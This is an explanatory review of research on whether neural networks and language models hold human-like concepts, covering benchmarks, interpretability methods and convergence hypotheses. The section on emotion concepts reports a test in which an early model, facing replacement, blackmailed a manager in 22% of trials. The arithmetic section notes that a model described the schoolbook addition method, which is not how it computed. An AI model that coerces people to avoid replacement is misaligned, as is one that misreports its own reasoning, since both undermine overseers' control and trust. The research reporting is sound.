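A keystone is a set of questions that no person can answer correctly while misunderstanding the concept. Keystones are valid for models if the set of interpretations models can have, F_l, is the same as the set people can have, F_h. They are also valid if F_l is only part of F_h, because models can then misunderstand the concept only in ways that people can. A model has Potemkin understanding if it answers the keystone correctly but has the wrong interpretation. The name comes from the fake villages that Potemkin is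 said to have built to impress visitors.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. They used the definition as the keystone. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. The researchers then asked the models to use the concepts they had defined correctly:

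| Task | Potemkin rate | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether something is an example | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Producing an example that meets given conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing something so that it becomes or stops being an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The error rate for the first task was doubled so that a rate of 1 would correspond to guessing. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. It then completed such a poem with a word that did not rhyme and, when asked, correctly said that the word did not rhyme.

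A wrong interpretation can still be consistent, like the belief in 5, 8 and 5 syllables. To test for consistency, the researchers had models produce examples and non-examples of each concept, then asked them to classify each one in a separate conversation. GPT-4o was inconsistent about 32% of the time, and the reasoning model o3-mini less than 2% of the time. In a second automatic test, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them and graded the answers. The grades from o3-mini were wrong about a third of the time. The model's concepts are unlikely to be both almost perfectly coherent and very incoherent, so the second test probably also measures other difficulties, such as spotting a small mistake in a long answer.

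*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the study for assuming that people who can define a concept can also use it. Students often memorise definitions without understanding them. The study didn't give people the same tasks, so their Potemkin rate is unknown. The post also objects that doubling the error rates makes them look worse, but it wrongly halves all three rates in the table when only the first was doubled. Its author still thinks people would do better than the models, and regards the results as some evidence that models generalise badly.

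The objection about definitions is a good one, because if people can memorise a definition, it is not a keystone even by the study's own standard. Mancoridis and colleagues partly answer it by also requiring correct answers to several questions about examples. Models that met this stricter condition were only modestly better at ten further questions. Without results from people, this shows that the models were unreliable, but not that their misunderstandings were unlike ours.

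### The same test on newer models

Beger, Yi and Mitchell's *PotARCin* (2026) applied the idea to five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, using 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. For each puzzle, a model had to solve it in the normal way, write a program for the rule, judge whether each of five pairs of grids followed the rule, produce a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from a result to a possible starting grid.

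The models solved 63% to 89% of the puzzles in the normal task, but passed all five further tests on only 21% to 58% of them. Gemini and Claude did about equally well on the normal task, yet Gemini passed all five tests about 21 percentage points more often.

Some of the drop is arithmetic. A model that passes each of five independent tests 85% of the time will pass all five only 44% of the time. Much of the drop also comes from unreliability. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were the same. To separate unreliability from gaps between different uses of a rule, Beger and colleagues took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed every test. When given the five different tests again, it failed at least one 25.5% of the time. When given a single test five times, it failed at least once 20.2% of the time. Testing different uses of a rule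 therefore revealed some additional failures, but most of the failures would have appeared anyway.

The researchers also found that models often contradicted rules they had stated correctly. When a model had written a correct program but gave a wrong answer on another test, the answer agreed with the program only 21% of the time. A low figure is expected, because a wrong answer will nearly always contradict a correct program, whatever caused the mistake. Each test also took place in a new conversation, so the model had to work out the rule again and could have settled on a different one, whereas a person who has just worked out a rule normally remembers it for the next question.

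On 50 new puzzles that the researchers made, the models passed all five tests only 1% to 8% of the time. Familiarity with the public puzzles had probably raised their earlier scores. The researchers checked that at least one colleague could solve each new puzzle in the normal way, but they didn't formally study how people do on the five tests. PotARCin repeats the main finding of the Potemkin study on much stronger models and leaves the same question open.

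### When a failure counts against a concept

People fail at these tasks too. On the ConceptARC tasks about "above and below", 31% of their first answers were wrong. They may have misread a picture, overlooked a detail or made a slip while colouring the grid, so these errors don't show that they lack the concept of "above".

Models can also fail for reasons unrelated to the concept. When Beger and colleagues gave the models pictures instead of digits, o3 stated the intended rule 40% of the time but produced the correct grid only 29% of the time, even with the help of computer code. Gemini stated the intended rule 24% of the time and produced the correct grid 6% of the time. The models often misjudged the size of the grid. In such cases, we would underestimate what a model has understood if we looked only at its answer.

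Failing to apply a rule every time is also weak evidence that a model hasn't grasped it. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) introduces 1,600 new tasks with ten test grids each. The best freely available model tested solved at least one grid in 93% of the tasks but all ten in only 23%. Even a solver who knew every rule would get all ten right in only about 35% of tasks if they had a 10% chance of making a mistake on each grid. The researchers did not test people on these tasks, so we cannot say how consistent a person would be.

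They also trained a small network from scratch on the example grids. With three examples per task, it solved all ten test grids in 2% of the tasks. With 24 examples, it did so in 58%, more than any of the much larger models had managed from three examples. The 2% result therefore showed only that the network had not learned the rules from so few examples, not that it was incapable of learning them.

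We can learn more from the pattern of mistakes than from their number. Slips are scattered, and many disappear when the solver tries again. A misunderstanding produces the same kind of mistake each time, such as always writing haikus with 5, 8 and 5 syllables. Someone who does this has an internal rule that covers many cases, but the rule is wrong. Failure is the strongest evidence that a solver lacks a concept when it occurs on exactly the cases that separate the concept from a simpler feature, when the solver can clearly perceive the case and express the answer, and when the failure persists after more examples. KataGo's trouble with rings meets these conditions best. The protein models' failures meet the first, but nobody has shown that further training would not help.

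Success is convincing under similar conditions. A network that recognises sweaters in drawings, on strange backgrounds and in unfamiliar materials is unlikely to depend on any of the simpler features in the table. If it can also use the category for something else, such as choosing clothes for cold weather, we have reason to think it has a concept and not just a good detector. Whether that concept is the human one depends on the cases where people and the network would still disagree. Researchers can test only the rival features they have thought of, and Ilyas and colleagues showed that networks can use features that people do not notice.

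## Concepts found by looking inside networks

Researchers can also look for concepts directly in a network's internal activity. Most methods test for coactivation much better than for functional role, the other of Freiesleben's two conditions.

### Directions for human concepts

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a way to ask whether an image network uses a concept of our choosing, such as "striped" in recognising zebras. The method looks for the concept in the activity of a whole layer:

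1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. For some concepts, 30 pictures were enough.
2. Run all the pictures through the network and record the activity of one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activity patterns apart. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures, is the concept activation vector for "striped".
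4. For each picture of a zebra, calculate whether the score for "zebra" would rise if the layer's activity moved slightly in this direction.

Suppose the layer has two units and the vector is (0.6, 0.8). For one picture, the zebra score rises at a rate of 3 as the first unit becomes more active and falls at a rate of 1 as the second does. A small step along the vector then raises the score at a rate of 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = 1. If such a step raises the zebra score for 80 out of 100 zebra pictures, "striped" gets a score of 0.8 for the zebra class.

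Even a meaningless set of pictures produces a vector. Kim's team therefore repeated the procedure with different random pictures, typically 500 times, and kept a concept only if its scores differed reliably from 0.5. In one layer, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed this check.

The researchers also tested the method in a case where they could check independently what each network relied on. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions that named the object, and made the captions less reliable for some networks than for others. They then removed the captions and measured how far accuracy fell. All four networks had recognised cabs mainly from the picture, while some had relied on the caption for cucumbers. The concept scores closely matched these results.

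The third step tests coactivation, since the classifier has to work on pictures it was not trained on. The fourth step tests a weak form of functional role, because it shows that a small push would change the prediction but not what would happen if the concept were removed. It also counts only the direction of the change, so a concept that raised the score by a tiny amount in every picture would get a perfect 1.

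### Basketballs or orange things

Räz (2023) objects in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* that a set of examples does not determine which concept the researchers have found. Freiesleben illustrates this with a set of pictures in which basketballs are the only orange objects. The resulting vector might represent "basketball" or "orange", and the procedure provides no way to tell which.

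Kim and colleagues, for example, made a vector for "CEO" and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The pictures most similar to the vector showed pinstripes, so it may have represented suits at least as much as chief executives.

One remedy is to add blue basketballs to the examples and oranges to the counterexamples. Räz accepts that choosing examples freely helps, but any finite set is still compatible with more than one concept. He suggests checking whether independent methods find the same concept, and testing the methods on artificial data in which every intermediate concept has a label. He doesn't conclude that networks lack concepts, and he sees evidence that they learn relations between concepts, such as which body parts go with which animals.

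Similar doubts apply to people, since children also learn "basketball" from a limited number of balls. But we can ask a child about a blue basketball, and we expect other people to generalise much as we do. We have less reason to expect an image network to do so when it may rely more on texture than on shape.

The method is also biased towards human concepts. As Freiesleben points out, it needs examples of the concept, so it cannot find one that nobody has thought of. Even if a hundred searches for human concepts succeeded, we would not know what share of the network's concepts are human.

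### One unit, one concept

To test whether single units represent concepts, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used pictures in which people had marked the regions that belong to 1,197 concepts, from "red" to "airplane". For each unit, they marked the places where it was most active, taking the top 0.5% of its activity over the whole collection. They then compared these places with the regions for each concept:

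overlap score = area in both regions / area in at least one of them.

If each region covers 100 pixels and they share 50, the score is 50/150, or about 33%. Bau's team called a unit a detector for a concept if the score was above 4%.

Freiesleben finds the numbers unimpressive. The threshold for matching a unit to a concept is low, and the best example shown reaches only about 30%. A single concept can also match many units, up to 37 for "airplane" in one network. Removing a unit reduces performance on a class by only around 8% on average, with one extreme case of 50%.

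The 4% threshold is correct, and Bau and colleagues defend it only by noting that other thresholds rank the networks in the same order. The 30% figure also fits *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), which singles out detectors for buses and airplanes because they score above 25%.

However, these percentages make the matches look worse than they are. Two regions of equal size that share almost half their area score only 30%. If a concept covers 1% of the pictures' total area, a unit that was active in random places would score about 0.3%, so even 4% is about twelve times better than chance. Units near the threshold do tend to be active where their concepts appear, but the overlap is too weak to justify naming the units after those concepts.

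Freiesleben's argument about removal is less convincing. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, trained AlexNet, an older image network, to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, then switched off its units one at a time. Switching off a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%. Switching off a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50%. We should expect this pattern if the units have the functional roles of "bed" and "waterfall", because most scenes contain neither.

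Chance partly explains why the worst result among 365 classes looks bad, but it would not explain why the bed unit mattered for rooms with beds. When the researchers removed the five most important units for a class together, accuracy on that class fell by about 28% on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%. Removing random units made almost no difference.

Freiesleben infers from the small losses caused by removing single units that removing all 37 airplane units would probably do little harm. The experiments by Zhou and colleagues with groups of units are evidence against this guess, but they do not refute it, because they used a different network and chose units by the damage their removal caused rather than by their overlap with a concept.

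An experiment by Bau and colleagues provides a better argument against the single-unit claim. They replaced the 256 units of one layer with 256 random mixtures of those units, and the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Networks therefore tend to line up their units with human concepts, since random mixtures would otherwise match as well. But as in the ticket example, mixing need not change the answers. When the researchers retrained the upper layers from scratch, accuracy was 51.7% with mixed units and 51.9% without mixing, so a network can do without units for single concepts with almost no loss of accuracy.

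### Sparse autoencoders

Some units respond to several unrelated things. Freiesleben describes one such unit. When researchers generated pictures to activate it as strongly as possible, the results looked like cat heads, car fronts and the bodies of bees. A popular explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have units by giving each concept a direction, meaning a pattern of activity across many units.

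For example, a layer with two units could represent "dog" as (1, 0), "bridge" as (−0.5, 0.87) and "anger" as (−0.5, −0.87). These three directions are evenly spaced around a circle. Later layers can distinguish the concepts as long as only one is relevant at a time, but neither unit corresponds to a single concept. Researchers call this arrangement superposition.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller kind of network that tries to recover such directions. It receives the activity of one layer and has to reproduce it by adding up a few directions from a long list:

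activity ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction that stays fixed after training, and each f is a strength that is zero for most inputs. Training reduces the reproduction error plus a penalty on the total strength, so the autoencoder learns directions that let it describe each input using only a few. Researchers call the directions features and label each one by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

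Unlike concept activation vectors, this method does not need anyone to choose the concepts beforehand. It produced the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest autoencoder in that study had about 34 million features, with fewer than 300 typically active at once. Beckmann and Queloz describe another feature from the same model, which responds to trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes. A later study found a feature for eyes that is active for descriptions of eyes in several languages, for the colon in a text smiley and for computer code that draws eyes.

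These features are abstract in the sense used here, because a colon and a line of code have almost nothing in common except that both can depict an eye. But the autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet captured only about two thirds of the variation in the layer's activity, and the rest may contain features that are harder to name.

### Emotion concepts in a language model

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) tests both of Freiesleben's conditions more fully than most studies. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, studied the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 using the older approach of starting from examples. They had the model write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, such as fear or pride. They then recorded the model's activity as it processed these stories, averaged it for each emotion and subtracted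 the average over all emotions, which gave them one direction per emotion.

To test coactivation, the researchers used texts quite different from the stories. In one, a user says they have taken a certain dose of a painkiller and asks for advice. As the researchers raised the dose to a dangerous level, activity in the direction for "afraid" increased and activity in the direction for "calm" decreased. The messages differed only in the dose and did not mention fear, so the "afraid" direction does more than detect the word.

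To test whether these directions affect behavior, the researchers pushed the model's activity along them. In one scenario, the model plays a company's email assistant that learns it is about to be replaced and that the manager responsible is having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed him in 22% of trials. Strengthening the "desperate" direction raised this rate, and strengthening the "calm" direction lowered it.

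Similar emotions also had similar directions, so the model's emotion concepts resemble ours both in when they apply and in how they relate to each other. This is plausible for a model trained on human writing, because furious and grateful customers write different emails. Sofroniew's team does not claim that the model feels anything. The directions mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the passage, including a fictional character's, rather than a lasting mood.

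Räz's objection applies here too. Stories about desperate people also tend to involve high stakes and little time. If the direction for "desperate" partly represents urgency, urgency could lead to the blackmail. The tests on different texts and the contrast with 170 other emotions make this less likely, but they cannot rule out every related concept. As in the Golden Gate Bridge example, pushing a direction is weaker evidence than removing it.

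The study provides little evidence about whether people compute emotions in the same way. In a comment on the results, the Luo Lab at Stanford considers it debatable whether we can learn about emotional computations in brains from those in a language model.

### Features in untrained networks

In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing and could not predict text. Another language model then described each feature in words and used the description to predict when the feature would be active. By this measure, the features of the random models were about as easy to interpret as those of trained ones.

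This is possible because text has structure before any network processes it. Random weights turn the word "bridge" into an arbitrary pattern of activity, but much the same one every time. An autoencoder can find that pattern, and whoever inspects the resulting feature will see that it is active for "bridge" and label it accordingly. The concept comes from the text and the person labelling the feature, not from anything the network learned.

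In 2026, Anton Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features. The autoencoders found only 9% of the features, although they reproduced 71% of the variation. On real language models, the researchers compared ordinary autoencoders with versions that had some components fixed at random values. The random versions did almost as well on interpretability (0.87, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones) and about as well when the researchers used the features to change specific information in the model (0.73 against 0.72).

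Defenders can reply that some features are harder to obtain than others. Heap and colleagues found that models with random weights mostly have features for particular words, while trained models also have more abstract ones. They recommend measuring this difference and always comparing against an untrained network. A network with random weights is very unlikely to produce the same pattern for a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge and a Japanese sentence about it. The Othello probes passed this kind of check, making far more errors on an untrained network than on the trained one.

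The results of Korznikov's team are harder to answer, because their random versions also passed a test of functional role. But the language models themselves were trained, so the concepts may well have been present in their activity. The results undermine the idea that an autoencoder divides this activity into the same pieces that the model uses. A named feature is therefore only a starting point for deciding whether networks have human concepts. Researchers also need to test it on varied cases, compare it with an untrained network and intervene on it.

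### Addition on a clock

Addition is a good test case because everyone agrees on the right answers, and researchers have worked out in detail how some small networks get them. These networks learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, seven hours after nine o'clock is four o'clock, so 9 + 7 = 4.

We can also add the hours as angles. Each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 7 is at 210°. Together they make 480°, which is one full turn plus 120°, the position of 4.

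In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer had learned a version of this method. Its dial had 113 positions, which gave 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The team trained it on 30% of these pairs, and for a long time it only memorised them. Then its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Beckmann and Queloz note that such late transitions, known as grokking, usually come with a fall in the network's internal complexity.

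The trained network represents each number by the height of several waves, that is, by the sine and cosine of an angle. It then combines two numbers by a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

For 9 and 7 on the 12-hour dial, this gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × (−0.5) = −0.5, which is the cosine of 120°. Finally, the network scores every possible answer by how close its angle is to the combined angle. With a single wave, the right answer, 4, scores 1, but its neighbours 3 and 5 score cos 30°, or 0.87, so a small error could produce the wrong answer. A second wave that turns five times as fast adds 1 to the score for 4 and subtracts 0.87 from each neighbour's score, so 4 now scores 2 and no other hour scores more than 1. The network in the study used five waves.

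Nanda's team confirmed this by removing waves. Performance dropped when they removed one of the five waves, but not when they removed frequencies the method does not need. The waves meet both of Freiesleben's conditions, and each covers all the numbers, as an abstraction should.

Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed that networks can also solve the task another way. Some of their networks also placed the numbers on a circle, but took the midpoint between the two being added. On the 12-hour dial, 9 and 7 add up to 4, as do 10 and 6, and both pairs have midpoints in the direction of 8. The midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the opposite direction, towards 2. All pairs that add up to 4 have midpoints on the line through 2 and 8, so the line determines the answer. The method fails for opposite hours, such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre of the dial, but waves of other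 speeds can make up for this. Zhong and colleagues called it the "pizza" method because these lines cut the dial into slices.

As with the orbits, the task could be solved in more than one way, and the method learned depended on the learner's design. Details such as how much a network used attention affected whether it learned the clock or the pizza method. Some networks used several methods at once.

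### How language models add

Language models learn addition from text that includes many explanations of how people do it. Yet in the models they examined, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues (2024) found many units that each follow a rough rule, rather than one method for arithmetic. One unit might be active when the answer lies between 150 and 180, and another when the answer leaves a certain remainder after division by some number.

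Each rule allows many answers, but together the rules can leave only one. If the problem is 226 − 68, a unit for answers between 150 and 180, a unit for answers ending in 8 and a unit for answers below 165 would leave only 158. Accuracy fell much more when the researchers switched off the units whose rules fitted a problem than when they switched off the same number of other important units. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark proposed a more orderly account of similar models, in which the models represent numbers as points on a spiral and add them by a form of the clock method. The two accounts may describe the same units at different levels of detail, since a unit that responds to a certain remainder also responds to a position on a dial.

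Jack Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. It uses two paths in parallel. One estimates that the answer is roughly 92. The other handles only the last digits and has a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which must give a sum ending in 5. The model combines the two results to get 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. It had learned from human texts how people explain addition, but had learned to add in a different way.

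Whether such a network has the human concept of addition depends on the sense of "human-like":

- Same extension: The small transformer gives the right answer for practically every pair on its dial, so it has the concept of addition modulo 113. It does not have the ordinary concept, because it has no way of representing 114. Language models add ordinary numbers, but without writing out steps they become unreliable as the numbers get longer.
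- Same inferential role: The small transformer fails completely, since it can do nothing with a sum except output it. A language model can use sums to split a bill or explain why the order of the numbers does not matter. But its explanation of carrying has little to do with how it adds, and in people these are more closely connected.
- Same computation: Nobody adds by multiplying cosines. The two paths in Claude are a little more familiar, because people also estimate, and many know by heart that 6 and 9 make 15. But they do not normally combine an estimate with a last digit to get an exact answer.

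Both the waves and the feature for last digits are internal states that cover many cases, as premise 2 requires. Lindsey and colleagues found that the same feature is active when the model predicts the year of a journal volume from its number, which involves addition even though the prompt doesn't ask for a sum. But the waves and the feature each contribute only a part of addition, so if the models have a concept of addition, it consists of many such parts working together.

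### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

Human concepts in a language model may come from its training text. AlphaZero is a better test of whether a task leads to human concepts on its own, because this DeepMind program learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games.

In 2022, Thomas McGrath and colleagues searched AlphaZero for human chess concepts. Many of these came from Stockfish, a chess program that used formulas written by people to assess features such as king safety and piece mobility. The researchers trained linear probes to predict the concepts from AlphaZero's activity at each layer and at many stages of its training. The probes predicted many of the concepts well, and their predictions improved as AlphaZero learned to play.

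The total value of a player's pieces is a weighted sum that a probe could calculate from the board alone, so finding it in the network is weak evidence that the network learned it. The evidence is better for concepts that are easier to read from later layers than from the input. The researchers did not remove the concepts to see whether play got worse, so these results support coactivation but not functional role.

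Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people did not have. When the program considers a position, it searches through possible continuations. The researchers looked for directions in the network's activity that were stronger along the chosen continuation than along ones it had rejected. They kept a direction only if it passed two tests:

- Teachability: A weaker version of AlphaZero trained on positions that illustrate the concept must then choose better moves in other positions where it applies.
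- Novelty: The direction must be easier to construct from the network's activity on AlphaZero's own games than from its activity on games between top human players.

Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve chess puzzles chosen to illustrate the concepts. In a second round they studied AlphaZero's moves in such puzzles, and in a third they tried to solve new ones. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often in the third round than in the first, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

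The experiment used only a dozen or so puzzles per round, so the smallest improvement may be a single puzzle. It also had no group of grandmasters who practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so the players might have improved just by getting used to the kind of puzzle. The test of teachability in the weaker program does not have this problem, and it suggests that the directions contain something general about good play.

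If the results hold up, AlphaZero has learned useful concepts that the best players lacked but could acquire. What matters for premise 3 is that these were not human concepts when AlphaZero learned them. AlphaZero seems to have both human and non-human concepts, as Freiesleben suspected networks in general do.

### Relying on a concept and needing it

Even if a human concept passes all these tests, we know only that this network relies on it, and another network might predict just as well without it.

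A network can depend on a feature that the task does not require. If we remove the waves that the clock method depends on, the network can no longer add. But modular addition does not require the clock method's step of multiplying sines and cosines, because the pizza networks skip it and are about as accurate. Similarly, removing the bed unit from AlexNet makes it worse at recognising bedrooms, but a version with mixed units does as well as the original and may have no unit for beds.

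To show that a concept is necessary, researchers would have to prevent networks from learning it and find that networks of every design then predict worse. Freiesleben describes a rare step toward such a test, in which Leavitt and Morcos trained image networks with a penalty on units that respond selectively to one class. Accuracy sometimes improved. This is evidence that networks don't need selective units, but they may still need the concepts, which they could have spread over many units. Nobody has a general way to stop a network from representing "bed" in any form while leaving everything else it learns intact.

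## Whether networks and people arrive at the same concepts

If people and many kinds of network independently arrived at the same concepts, the reason would probably be that something about the world, the tasks or the learners favours those concepts, rather than chance. Two hypotheses predict such agreement, and both are relevant to premise 3, that the concepts hard tasks require are the ones people use.

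### Natural abstractions

The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI safety researcher John Wentworth put forward in 2021, combines three claims:

- The world can be summarised compactly. For most systems, a short summary contains everything about the system that matters far away from it.
- Many kinds of learner find roughly the same summaries.
- These summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and speech.

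Wentworth's standard example for the first claim is a gas. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, and their collisions magnify any small uncertainty in their positions until only a few quantities, such as the total energy, remain predictable. Someone across the room therefore needs to know only the temperature, pressure and volume. In an early test, Wentworth built a large random network of variables and compared distant regions of 110 variables each. Between about 3 and 10 numbers captured the information one region carried about another. This supports the claim about compact summaries in a simple case, but it cannot show that people use such summaries, because nobody has concepts for parts of a random network.

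The argument for convergence is that learners with different goals all have a reason to find a summary that matters in many places, because it is useful for many purposes. A learner could manage without it only with vastly more computing power or data. Wentworth also expects the good summaries to be few and distinct. If dots on a page form six clumps, one grouping method may find all six and another may merge them into two or three. The methods may disagree slightly about the borders, but they will not find an endless range of groupings in between.

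Wentworth's evidence that people use these summaries is that people can learn a word's meaning from a handful of examples. This would be impossible if any collection of things could be the meaning, so speaker and listener must be choosing from the same short list of candidates. But this shows only that people share a list with each other. They may share it because there are few good candidates in the world or because they have similar brains, and only the first explanation would extend to neural networks.

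### Different goals, different abstractions

Critics of the hypothesis reply that learners converge only as far as they are already alike. For example, a learner with a black-and-white camera will not form the concept of blue. Different goals can also lead learners to different concepts, even when everything else is equal.

In a hypothetical game, players can change the colour of any square on a six-by-six grid of black and white squares. One player scores for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. Another scores for white squares around the rim and black squares in the middle. If both have too little memory to treat all 36 squares separately, the first will need the concept "top half" and the second the concept "middle". Neither has any use for the other's concept, although they see the same board. The critics conclude that the hypothesis holds only for learners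 with similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals. With all these conditions added, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical learners learn identical concepts.

Defenders reply that deaf-blind people master the concepts others use, even though they get their information through touch, so a difference in senses may matter less than it seems. Wentworth accepts that goals influence which abstractions a learner uses, but holds that they do not change which ones are available. Another defender suggests putting both players on the same board, where each has to predict what the other will do and so has a reason to learn both sets of concepts.

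Wentworth's reply saves the hypothesis but weakens the case for premise 3. If a learner's goals determine which abstractions it uses, a network can do its task well with abstractions that people don't use. The orbit networks fit this description, since they could represent either ellipses or forces, and the number of past positions influenced which one a network represented.

The reply about the shared board supports premise 3 better, at least for language models. These models have to predict what people write, so people's concepts are part of the world they learn about, whether or not those concepts are natural in any other sense. This also suggests that some human concepts are easier than others to find without studying people. The concept of a tree depends mostly on trees, while the concept of justice probably also depends on human social instincts and history.

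### Comparing networks by their neighbours

The other hypothesis is about existing networks. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. Pictures and texts correspond to the shadows, and the networks are supposedly learning about the things that cast them.

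A network turns each input into a list of numbers, but the numbers in two networks are not directly comparable, and the lists may even have different lengths. Huh and his co-authors therefore compared which items each network places close together. They took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions, gave the pictures to an image network and the captions to a language model, and compared them in three steps:

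1. For each picture, find the 10 other pictures whose activity in the image network is most similar.
2. For its caption, find the 10 other captions whose activity in the language model is most similar.
3. Count how many of the 10 items are the same in both lists, divide by 10 and average over all the items.

If a photograph of a violin and its caption share two neighbours, their score is 0.2. Unrelated networks would score about 0.01 on average.

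Language models that predicted text better tended to match image networks more closely. Among 78 image networks, those that did well on a wide range of tasks resembled each other more than the weaker ones did. However, the highest score between pictures and text was only 0.16, so more than eight in ten neighbours differed. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this mismatch is noise or a real difference.

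A high score would not show that two networks have the same concepts, either. In the ticket example, one network has separate units for adults and children, and the other has units for their total and their difference. The distance between any two groups is √2 times as large in the second network as in the first. Every group therefore has the same neighbours in both, and the networks get a perfect score of 1, although only the first has a unit for adults.

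### Three proposed causes

Huh's team suggests three reasons why networks might converge:

- More tasks: fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, so networks trained on more tasks have fewer options.
- Greater size: if there is a best representation, larger networks are more likely to be able to reach it.
- Simplicity: networks tend to find simple solutions, and the team expects this tendency to be stronger in larger ones.

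The team also gives a proof for an idealised world in which every event has exactly one picture and one caption. The proof concerns networks that learn to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. For the ideal network of this kind, the similarity between two observations is, apart from a constant, the logarithm of how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. Suppose rain and umbrellas each appear in 1% of all moments and appear together in 0.5%. If they were unrelated, they would appear together in only 0.01%, so they coincide 50 times as often as by chance. Leaving out the constant, their similarity is log 50, or about 3.9. In the idealised world, pictures coincide exactly as often as their captions do, so an image network and a language model would arrive at the same similarities.

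Real pictures and captions do not match one to one. A caption rarely mentions the position of every leaf, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that a picture can hardly express a belief in freedom of speech. They expect the information that pictures and captions share to limit agreement. They also restrict the hypothesis to systems that are good at many tasks, because a single-purpose system may do better with shortcuts.

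The three causes give reasons to expect fewer solutions, but not just one. Simplicity would lead networks to the truth only if the simplest solution for a network were also the one that matches the world. The LessWrong post *an ontology of representations limits of universality* identifies this as an unstated assumption of the hypothesis. The hypothesis also does not guarantee that people would recognise the result. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out that a representation can be common to many models and still make no sense to a person. For example, a second network learned to use the faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied, although people cannot see them.

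### Correcting for size

Several research groups re-examined the evidence in 2026. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that two effects make large networks look more alike than they are.

The first effect comes from width, the number of units in a layer. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is the most widely used measure that compares the whole pattern of similarities among items. When a layer has many units and the sample has few items, even two sets of random numbers get a CKA score well above zero. The other effect comes from depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. If one network has 24 layers and the other has 32, there are 768 pairs of layers, any of which could score high by chance, and deeper networks have more.

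The remedy is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures, repeat the whole search for the best pair of layers, and see what scores arise by chance. If s is the real score and τ is the value that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, the corrected score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. For example, if the real score is 0.30 and τ is 0.20, the corrected score is 0.125.

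Gröger's team applied this to 204 pairs of image and language networks. Before the correction, CKA scores correlated strongly with the ability of the language model (0.86). Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with size. The score based on nearest neighbours still had a correlation of about 0.85. The networks increasingly matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the items were. The team describes its conclusion as a refinement of the original hypothesis and names it after Plato's student Aristotle.

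In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object that this comparison changed two things at once. The nearest-neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two, they drew the shortest network of links connecting all the items for each model, then counted the links that two models shared. More capable models also agreed more on these links, even after Gröger's correction.

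They then gave each shared link less weight the more its length differed between the models. With a tolerant setting, a link twice as long in one model as in the other got half weight. With a strict setting it got almost no weight, and most of the trend disappeared. So the main distinction seems to be between which items are related and how closely they are related, not between local and global structure. However, the shortest network of links always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, so this measure is not purely global.

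*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) ranks such criteria by strength. The original claim requires the strongest kind of agreement, whereas overlap between neighbours is one of the weakest.

### From a thousand items to fifteen million

A sample of 1,024 items may be too small to test even agreement about neighbours. If it contains only a few cars, any reasonably good network will place them together because nothing else in the sample is more similar. With millions of items, each car has closer matches. The image network may then match a car with others seen from the same angle, while the language model matches its caption with others about the same make.

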